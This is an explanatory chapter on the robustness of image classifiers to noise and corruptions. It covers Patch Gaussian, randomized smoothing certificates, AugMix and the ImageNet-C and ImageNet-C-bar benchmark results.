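A grid search can find the worst rotation but not the worst noise, because noise changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image separately. As with random rotations, training on random noise raises average accuracy a good deal and worst-case accuracy much less. But for Gaussian noise, a simple formula relates average to worst-case accuracy, and one defence uses it to prove that no small perturbation can change the classifier's answer.

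### Cutout, Gaussian noise and Patch Gaussian

Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, compared three ways of altering a training image.

- Cutout blanks out part of the picture. The program picks a random point in the image, centres a square of W × W pixels on it and fills the square with the average colour of the dataset. The square may hang over the edge.
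- Gaussian noise affects the whole picture. The program draws a noise level σ at random between 0 and a chosen maximum. It then adds a separate random number to every pixel value, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and clips any result below 0 or above 1.
- Patch Gaussian picks a square as Cutout does and a noise level as Gaussian noise does, and adds the noise only inside the square.

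Patch Gaussian becomes ordinary Gaussian noise when its window covers the whole image. A 64-pixel window covers a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image wherever the window is centred. At a high noise level, Patch Gaussian comes close to Cutout because the noise destroys the picture inside the window, although it leaves speckle where Cutout leaves a flat colour. At σ = 1, about 62% of mid-grey pixel values end up at 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose a 25-pixel window, which covers about 40% of the picture on average, and a maximum σ of 1.

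To choose the settings, they considered only networks that reached a minimum clean accuracy, such as 76.0% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and took the one that lost the least accuracy under Gaussian noise at six levels from 0.1 to 1.0. This avoided tuning on the corruption benchmark. But no ResNet-50 trained with whole-image noise reached 76.0%, so they used the one with the highest clean accuracy, which was trained with a maximum σ of only 0.1. The results therefore compare the methods at similar clean accuracy, and understate how much robustness whole-image noise can give a developer who accepts a larger loss of clean accuracy.

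### Results on common corruptions

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, with AlexNet again as the baseline for mCE. The fourth column leaves out the three noise corruptions, which resemble the training noise, and the last column is for fog alone.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | mCE without noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 58.9 |
| Cutout | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 59.9 |
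| Gaussian noise | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.4 | 59.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 56.6 |

In ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian reduced mCE by 3.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. About two thirds of the mCE gain remained without the noise corruptions, so the network also handled other corruptions better. Cutout did not improve robustness. In the larger ResNet-200, Patch Gaussian reduced mCE from 67.5 to 60.4 and left clean accuracy about the same, at 78.7%. On CIFAR-10, it raised a Wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6% and cut its corruption error by a fifth. Whole-image noise cut that error by 11% but lowered clean accuracy to 94.1%. Patch Gaussian therefore improved robustness without a loss of accuracy, as the paper's title claims, in ResNet-200 and the Wide ResNet, but only approximately in ResNet-50.

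JPEG compression complicates the ImageNet-C figures, because the benchmark's creators distribute the corrupted images as JPEG files. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a noise-trained Inception network on the most severe Gaussian noise. It scored 57% when they added the noise directly and 10% on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues also tested 12 corruptions without the extra compression. Compared with the standard ResNet-50, corruption error fell by 10% with whole-image noise and 13% with Patch Gaussian. Without the noise corruptions, it fell by only 1% and 3%, so most of the benefit in this version of the test came from them.

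Patch Gaussian also helped a network that locates objects in photographs. Average precision, the usual score for this task, rose from 33.2 to 34.2 on clean images and from 11.6 to 26.1 on noisy ones. Whole-image noise also raised the score to 26.1 on noisy images but lowered it on clean ones.

Another way to limit the loss of performance on clean images is to add noise to only some of the training images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of noisy training images from 0% to 100%, with ten runs per setting. Adding noise to 10% of the images gave most of the improvement on noisy test images and had little effect on performance on clean ones. Strong noise (σ = 0.5) reduced performance on clean images more, especially when the share was high. The test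 noise had the same type and strength as the training noise, so the study doesn't show whether such a small share also helps with other corruptions.

### Which frequencies the network learns to ignore

Training with noise over the whole image improves accuracy on some corruptions and greatly reduces it on others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to σ = 0.1. Accuracy on shot noise, the grain of photographs taken in poor light, rose from 68% to 92%, and average accuracy over 15 corruptions rose from 77% to 83%. But accuracy fell from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on reduced contrast. Ford and colleagues found a larger drop at the most severe contrast setting, from 86% to 19%.

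These losses hardly affect average accuracy but clearly affect mCE, which fell only from 100 to 98 when Yin and colleagues used the standard network as the baseline. The standard network made few errors in fog, so the increase in error rate from 10% to 28% nearly tripled the ratio for fog and offset large gains on other corruptions.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves. Broad, low-frequency waves form the large areas of light and dark, and narrow, high-frequency waves form fine texture and sharp edges. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so the noise obscures the image mainly at high frequencies. Blur also affects mostly high frequencies, whereas fog and reduced contrast affect mostly low ones.

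The researchers tested which frequencies a network depends on by adding a single wave of fixed ℓ2 length to test images and measuring the error rate for each frequency and orientation. The standard CIFAR-10 network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. When they added random noise in only the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the noise-trained one. Adversarial training had a similar effect and also reduced accuracy on foggy images to 73%.

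A plausible reason why training with noise lowers accuracy in fog is that noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to ignore it and depends more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog disturbs. Experiments with filters support this explanation. On ImageNet, a standard network had 57% accuracy in fog, compared with 40% for a network that received only the low frequencies of each image and 65% for one that received only the higher frequencies.

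Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to do without high frequencies but not without low ones, which contain most of the picture. Real fog and fog noise also differ in how their waves line up, which average strength doesn't measure.

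Patch Gaussian avoids much of the loss. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues examined the first layer of each network and found that training with whole-image noise made it filter out high frequencies. Networks trained with Cutout kept this information but remained sensitive to high-frequency disturbances. With Patch Gaussian, the first layer still passed on high frequencies, but the network's predictions were less sensitive to disturbances at those frequencies. On images stripped of their low frequencies, the Patch Gaussian network performed as well as the standard one, while the network trained with whole-image noise did much worse. This is probably because the area outside the noisy square keeps its fine detail, so a network that ignored such detail everywhere would lose accuracy during training. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it used much stronger settings for Cutout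 and whole-image noise than those in the table above.

An attacker can still fool a network that ignores high frequencies by using broad, low-frequency patterns. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against a standard network were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, as photographs are. Adding a single strong wave, chosen without gradients, reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects.

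### How noise errors predict crafted perturbations

A network's error rate under random noise also gives a rough idea of how close the nearest crafted error is. Ford and colleagues start with a linear classifier, for which the relation is exact. Its boundary is flat, and all the errors lie on the far side (a half-space). Let d be the distance from an image to this boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normally distributed number, also with standard deviation σ, and an error occurs when it exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the error rate μ is

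μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33. A typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image is far longer, at σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, but almost all of it is parallel to the boundary. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs less than a twentieth of that length. For the toy classifier described earlier, a distance of 0.23 means changing each pixel value by about one brightness step.

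The formula also shows why it is hard to move the boundary far by training with noise. Doubling the distance to 0.47 at the same σ would require reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to less than two in a million. Real networks have far higher error rates. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but it classified only 77.5% of noisy test images correctly.

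Deep networks don't have flat boundaries, so the researchers checked the formula by experiment. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For both standard and noise-trained networks, most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images were close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors somewhat farther away than predicted. Individual images can also deviate. For example, a network mistook one panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies, so the formula predicts an error of that kind at a distance of 0.25. PGD found one at 0.19, but an attack that accepted any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

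One part of the argument holds for any network. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution, at least half of the noisy copies of an image are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate on noisy copies and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is true whatever shape the set of errors has, and for a given error rate the distance is greatest when the boundary is flat. A network that often fails under random noise therefore cannot resist small crafted changes to most noisy images. The theorem does not limit how far the clean image is from an error.

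Training on noise should therefore give some protection against crafted perturbations. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, smaller than that from adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that noise gave almost no protection on MNIST, but they allowed very large perturbations, up to 0.25 per pixel value. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues did not consider crafted perturbations, so we can't tell from their results how well Patch Gaussian would protect against them.

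Networks that are robust to crafted perturbations aren't always robust to noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network scored 78.2% under noise with σ = 0.3, while a standard one scored 96.9%. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold, which removes small changes but not larger ones.

Gaussian noise is nevertheless useful for a first check on a proposed defence, since the test takes minutes. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had relied on gradient masking, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none made its network more accurate under Gaussian noise. If a new defence also fails to improve this accuracy, it may rely on gradient masking too.

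### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used nearly the same formula to obtain a guarantee. In randomized smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the class that wins the vote. Mathematically, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that the underlying network f is most likely to give under noise:

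g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c),

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Suppose f returns the winning class with probability p, and p is greater than ½. Then no perturbation δ with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of g. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed the method with a looser guarantee.

The proof asks how many votes an attacker could take away. Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all possible networks that give the winning class with probability p before the move, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for that network, the winning class keeps a probability of

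Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof assumes nothing else about the network, so it applies to any architecture and size. This radius is the largest that p alone can justify, because any longer perturbation changes the vote of some network with the same p.

If the error rate is μ = 1 − p, the radius equals the distance in Ford's formula. Voting guarantees that the nearest error is at least this far away. Without voting, the distance is only an estimate, even if the network was trained on noise.

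Like voting over rotated copies, smoothing works well only if the network has learned to recognise the altered images, so Cohen and colleagues train the network with Gaussian noise at the same σ they use for voting. Whole-image noise is more useful for this training than Patch Gaussian would be in its usual form, because the copies used for voting have no clean area.

The probability p isn't directly observable, so the system estimates it in two steps.

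- It classifies 100 noisy copies to find the likely winner.
- It classifies 100,000 more and counts the votes for that class. From the count, it computes a lower limit for p that is correct with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is above ½, it returns the class and the radius. Otherwise, it abstains.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. A count of 99,000 votes out of 100,000 would give a lower limit on p of about 0.989 and a radius of 0.57. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, three times the radius. The certificate covers every perturbation that changes each pixel value by up to 2.7 brightness steps.

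Certifying a radius of 1.74 at this noise level would require the network to fail on fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion. With σ = 0.75, p = 0.99 is enough, but the noise then hides much of the picture, and few networks reach 99%. The main trade-off in randomized smoothing is that stronger noise allows larger radii but reduces accuracy.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for p stays slightly below 1, and the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) gives a total of over 1,500 GPU-hours for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

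With so few copies, however, the vote is sometimes too close for the system to choose a class, and it abstained on 12% of unaltered ImageNet images. An attacker can also make it abstain by adding a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which can bring the vote close to a tie but can't make the wrong class win.

### Certified accuracy in recent work

Most recent systems first denoise each copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, and then pass the result to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The guarantee still holds because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as the network f.

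Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved the classifier that follows the denoiser. A denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so its output differs slightly from a real photograph. They used gradients to find noise that most degraded the classifier's predictions after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting images.

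*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed network to choose the noise level σ for each image and a second to classify the image with noise at that level. An attacker might try to change the chosen σ, so the system certifies both decisions and reports the smaller of the two certified radii.

The table shows certified accuracy in percent at several ℓ2 radii. The CIFAR-10 figures for Cohen and colleagues come from the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues.

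| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.75 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 32 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 |
| Sun and colleagues | 57.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the networks and test images differ. The ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues and from Hedayatnia and colleagues also come from more than one noise level, whereas each row for Sun and colleagues describes a single system. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. Even so, certified accuracy on ImageNet has clearly risen since 2019, but progress on CIFAR-10 at small radii is less clear. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that combines smoothing with adversarial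 training, reached 74.9% at radius 0.25 and 63.4% at radius 0.5, slightly above the newer results.

Smoothing still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) lists a clean accuracy of 88.6% for BEiT-Large, a pretrained ImageNet classifier. When Sun and colleagues used a BEiT model of this size to classify denoised images, it scored 74.4% with σ = 0.5 and 56.0% with σ = 1.0.

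The radii are also small compared with the usual pixel budgets. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 12, far beyond any radius in the table. On CIFAR-10, where images are smaller, the same change has a length of about 1.75, and Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images at that radius. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD with the 8/255 budget, but that accuracy is not guaranteed against other attacks. The certificate also covers more perturbations than the pixel budget does, because a perturbation of length 1.75 can be concentrated in a few pixels.

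## Mixed augmentation recipes and unfamiliar corruptions

Training a network on noisy images makes it more accurate on noisy images but can make it less accurate on foggy ones. Since nobody can list every possible corruption in advance, researchers have tried training on random mixtures of many image operations, hoping the variety would prepare a network for corruptions it has never seen. The best-known recipe, AugMix, works well on the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, but later studies found that part of its gain depends on how closely the benchmark's corruptions resemble the training images.

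### How ImageNet-C scores a network

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG). A network's score on each corruption is its total error as a percentage of AlexNet's, and the mCE is the average of these scores. This example uses invented error rates for two corruptions.

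| Error rate (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, network | 25 | 27 | 30 | 35 | 43 | 160 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 45 | 49 | 55 | 63 | 68 | 280 |
| Noise, network | 40 | 52 | 70 | 86 | 96 | 344 |
| Noise, AlexNet | 70 | 82 | 92 | 97 | 99 | 440 |

The network scores 160/280 = 57.1 on brightness and 344/440 = 78.2 on noise, so its mCE over the two is 67.7. Cutting its error rate by five percentage points at every severity would lower the brightness score by 8.9 but the noise score by only 5.7, so the same improvement counts for more on corruptions that AlexNet handles well.

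Scores from different studies are hard to compare. The AugMix paper reports an mCE of 80.6 for its standard ResNet-50, about 4 points worse than Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for theirs, although the two networks have the same clean accuracy.

The benchmark is meant to measure how networks perform on unfamiliar corruptions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 it uses. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

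### How AugMix alters an image

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) takes its operations from AutoAugment, a method that searches for the combination of operations that gives the best accuracy. It leaves out those that overlap with ImageNet-C (contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout) and uses no noise or blur. Of the nine remaining operations, five are geometric, such as rotating and shifting, and four alter colours, such as posterising (using fewer brightness levels) and solarising (inverting the brightest pixels).

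The program alters each training image x in three steps.

- It builds three chains. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations to x, with random strength, and produces an image c₁, c₂ or c₃.
- It averages the three images with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which with the default setting makes every split equally likely.
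- It blends the result with the original, using a random share m between 0 and 1:

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃).

For example, with chain weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and m = 0.4, the original makes up 40% of the final image and the chains contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. A long chain of operations soon makes a picture unrecognisable. Blending several short chains gives as much variety and keeps the image closer to the original.

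AugMix also changes the loss. The program makes two independent mixtures of each image, and the network minimises

L(p, y) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂),

where p, p₁ and p₂ are its class probabilities for the original and the two mixtures, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures disagreement. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three predictions from their mean. If a network with two classes gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.07. For 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 it is about 0.25, and for three equal predictions it is zero.

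The ordinary loss uses only the original image. The mixtures affect training through the consistency term, which compares the network's predictions with one another, not with the label. Training is slower because the network processes three versions of every image, but classification takes no longer.

### What AugMix achieves

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last column comes from ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of short sequences in which, for example, a picture gradually brightens or tilts. The column shows how often the predicted class changes from frame to frame, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate. Hendrycks and colleagues used Patch Uniform, a version of Patch Gaussian with uniform noise, because the test includes Gaussian noise.

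| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| Patch Uniform | 75.5 | 74.3 | 45.3 |
| AutoAugment without overlapping operations | 77.2 | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| Stylised images | 72.8 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix and stylised images | 74.8 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

AugMix lowered mCE by 12.2 points and raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points. But the AugMix and AutoAugment networks trained for 180 epochs, twice the usual length, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

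On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, average error across four network designs fell from 29.0% to 12.5%, while error on clean images hardly changed. The typical gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy on corrupted images also fell, from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points.

Most of the benefit comes from varying the augmentations. A Wide ResNet had a CIFAR-10-C error of 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% when each training image went through one random chain of augmentations. Mixing several chains reduced the error to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 11.2%. Combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends two different photographs, raised it to 13.3%, so more mixing isn't always better.

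DeepAugment adds a source of variety that AugMix lacks. It randomly distorts the weights of an image-to-image network, such as one built to sharpen pictures, and then passes each training image through that network. The output shows the same object with distortions that nobody designed by hand. The two methods complement each other. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), DeepAugment alone gave an mCE of 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered this to 53.6, with 75.8% clean accuracy.

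### AugMix under attack

AugMix draws its operations at random, so training doesn't search for the worst case. Hendrycks and colleagues measured their AugMix networks' robustness to corruptions, stability and calibration, but didn't attack them. *AugRmixAT* (2022) tested AugMix networks on CIFAR-10 with white-box PGD of 10 and 20 steps. Its own network, trained with both mixed augmentation and adversarial training, was the most accurate under these attacks.

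*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared several recipes on both corruptions and adversarial attacks. Recipes that produce some altered copies close to the original image, such as AugMix, made models more robust overall than standard training did. StyleAug, which produces no such copies, brought no gain. However, standard training gives little protection from white-box attacks, so a model can improve on it and still be vulnerable. Kamath and colleagues found that training on random rotations alone gave their networks no protection from PGD.

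Adversarial training also does little to protect against corruptions. In the AugMix comparison, adversarially trained networks had an average error of 27.2% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly lower than that of networks with standard training. Their error on clean images was 17.3%, compared with 5.4% for standard training.

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

Part of the evidence for varied augmentation comes from an experiment by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and collected 82,880 answers from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. They also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on a single distortion. Each network outperformed the human observers on the distortion it was trained on.

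Training on distorted images gave networks very narrow robustness. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to the chance level of 6.25% on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. A network trained on eight distortions had high accuracy on all eight, but scored 11% to 14% on the one noise type left out. A network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

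Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found the opposite. A ResNet-50 trained with properly tuned Gaussian and speckle noise did well on corruptions it had not seen and matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. The noise strength may account for some of the disagreement, because Geirhos and colleagues drew it evenly from the levels in their test instead of tuning it. The tests also differ, since Geirhos and colleagues looked at transfer to one difficult noise type, whereas three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noise. *NoisyMix* (2022), which trains on white noise, was about 4 points more accurate than AugMix on ImageNet-C. The paper also gives its average without the three noise corruptions, which makes the comparison fairer.

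### Similarity between training and test

Test corruptions can resemble the training images even when they are left out of training. A shifted copy of an image laid over the original looks like motion blur, and AugMix often produces such overlays. Its largest gains on ImageNet-C were for contrast, where the error score fell from 79 to 58, and motion blur, where it fell from 84 to 66.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to measure this resemblance. They took a network trained with ordinary augmentation and recorded how an operation t changes the values h in its last hidden layer, averaged over images:

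f(t) = average over x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

Two operations are similar if their f values are close together. To compare a whole augmentation scheme with a corruption, they sampled 100,000 augmentations and took the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest one. They used the nearest sample because a network needs only a few relevant examples. In one test, they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero. (Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues likewise got most of the benefit of noise training from 10% noisy images.)

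Mintun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of the 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations, then compared its errors on each corruption with the measured distance between the subset and that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, so subsets closer to a corruption usually gave fewer errors on it. Shifting helped with motion blur, and solarising helped with impulse noise, as both insert bright pixels. Brightness showed little correlation.

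If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on a benchmark of dissimilar corruptions. To test this, the researchers wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard of hidden squares and ripples of a single frequency. They chose these before looking at how any augmentation performed, and set the severities so that a standard network would have about the same error on the new set, called ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. The table gives average error in percent for ResNet-50, not normalised by AlexNet's error. The last column gives the reduction in error on ImageNet-C-bar, compared with standard training, divided by the reduction on ImageNet-C.

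| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were level on the old benchmark but differed by more than 4 points on the new one. The broad recipes kept over half of their gains, which is better than the paper's phrase "typically quite poor" might suggest. But much of the remaining gain came from a few corruptions. AugMix cut the error on one new type of noise from 68.6% to 43.2% but barely changed the error on sparkles. Excluding that noise and the checkerboard, AugMix's average error was 54.3%, against 57.4% for standard training, and AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were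 hardly better than standard training.

The new corruptions are not simply harder, since five networks whose robustness doesn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, and a vision transformer's error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%. A practical response is to hold back some corruptions for a final test, as one holds back test images, because fifteen corruptions are a very small sample of possible damage.

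### Photographs from other sources

All these corruptions are computer operations on existing photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether models that resist them also do better on unmodified pictures from new sources. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The natural tests included ImageNetV2, a new set of images collected by repeating the process used for ImageNet's test set; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and video frames.

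More accurate networks do better on nearly every test, so the researchers separated robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the standard ones, using models with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds the prediction:

ρ = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on standard images).

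If ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy usually reach 68% on the new images, a network with the same standard accuracy that reaches 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Many models had high effective robustness to corruptions, but this correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. For PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.05. On video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones.

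Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural tests, and it didn't always work. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while one trained on 300 million images lost 0.2 points. In the best case, extra data cut the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Results differed on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. DeepAugment with AugMix achieved an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and models with extra training data reached up to 29.1. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over to real changes that resemble the training operations, though they did not test this on real images. Their suggestion would fit the results on both datasets, since paintings alter texture and colour much as these recipes do, while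 ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs.

### Networks in 2026

Newer training recipes and network designs reduce corruption error more than AugMix does. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the following figures. Both error columns show mean corruption error (mCE). A modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
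|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

AugMix gains only 3.9 points on ImageNet-C in the table, a third of the gain originally reported, and does slightly worse than Mixup. Its gain is no smaller on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, which conflicts with the earlier finding. Differences in training may explain this, since little of such a small gain could depend on the benchmark. The modern recipes include augmentation, so the table shows improvement over AugMix, but not over augmentation in general.

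The study's own method looks for internal features that change little when an image is corrupted, keeps the filters that produce them and adds flipped or shuffled copies of those filters. Applied to the AugMix network, it lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but raised it on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8 to 75.4, so the gain on the familiar benchmark again did not extend to the other.

The same group examined where in the network AugMix acts in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026). They attached simple classifiers to different layers of a ResNet-50 and compared accuracy on clean and corrupted images. AugMix narrowed the gap between the two accuracies in the deeper layers and left the early layers almost unchanged. In ordinary training, the early layers were most stable at the start. Returning them to an earlier state partway through training raised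 ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 43.1% without AugMix, and to 46.5% with an improved recipe.

Large-scale pretraining has probably overtaken augmentation alone. Mintun and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on weakly labelled Instagram photographs. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, compared with 41.0% and 48.3% for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The gap was wider on ImageNet-C-bar, which has the less familiar corruptions, but the pretrained network was also much larger, so the difference can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

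Augmentation is still useful after pretraining. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) note in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* that pretrained vision transformers still struggle with heavily damaged images. They trained a copy of a pretrained network on damaged images to reproduce the features that the original network computes from the clean versions. This outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on damaged images in most of their tests. They tested each copy on the same type and strength of damage it had trained on, so the results don't show how well the method handles unfamiliar corruptions.

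### Keeping the test out of the training

Comparing two methods can mislead when only one was trained on something like the test conditions. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained small networks to recognise traffic signs and tested them in snow and rain. In the heaviest rain, a network trained with AugMix scored 29.7%, while one trained only on clean signs scored 57.9%. The best method, which scored 70.2%, used a second network trained to generate realistic weather effects and searched for those that caused the most errors.

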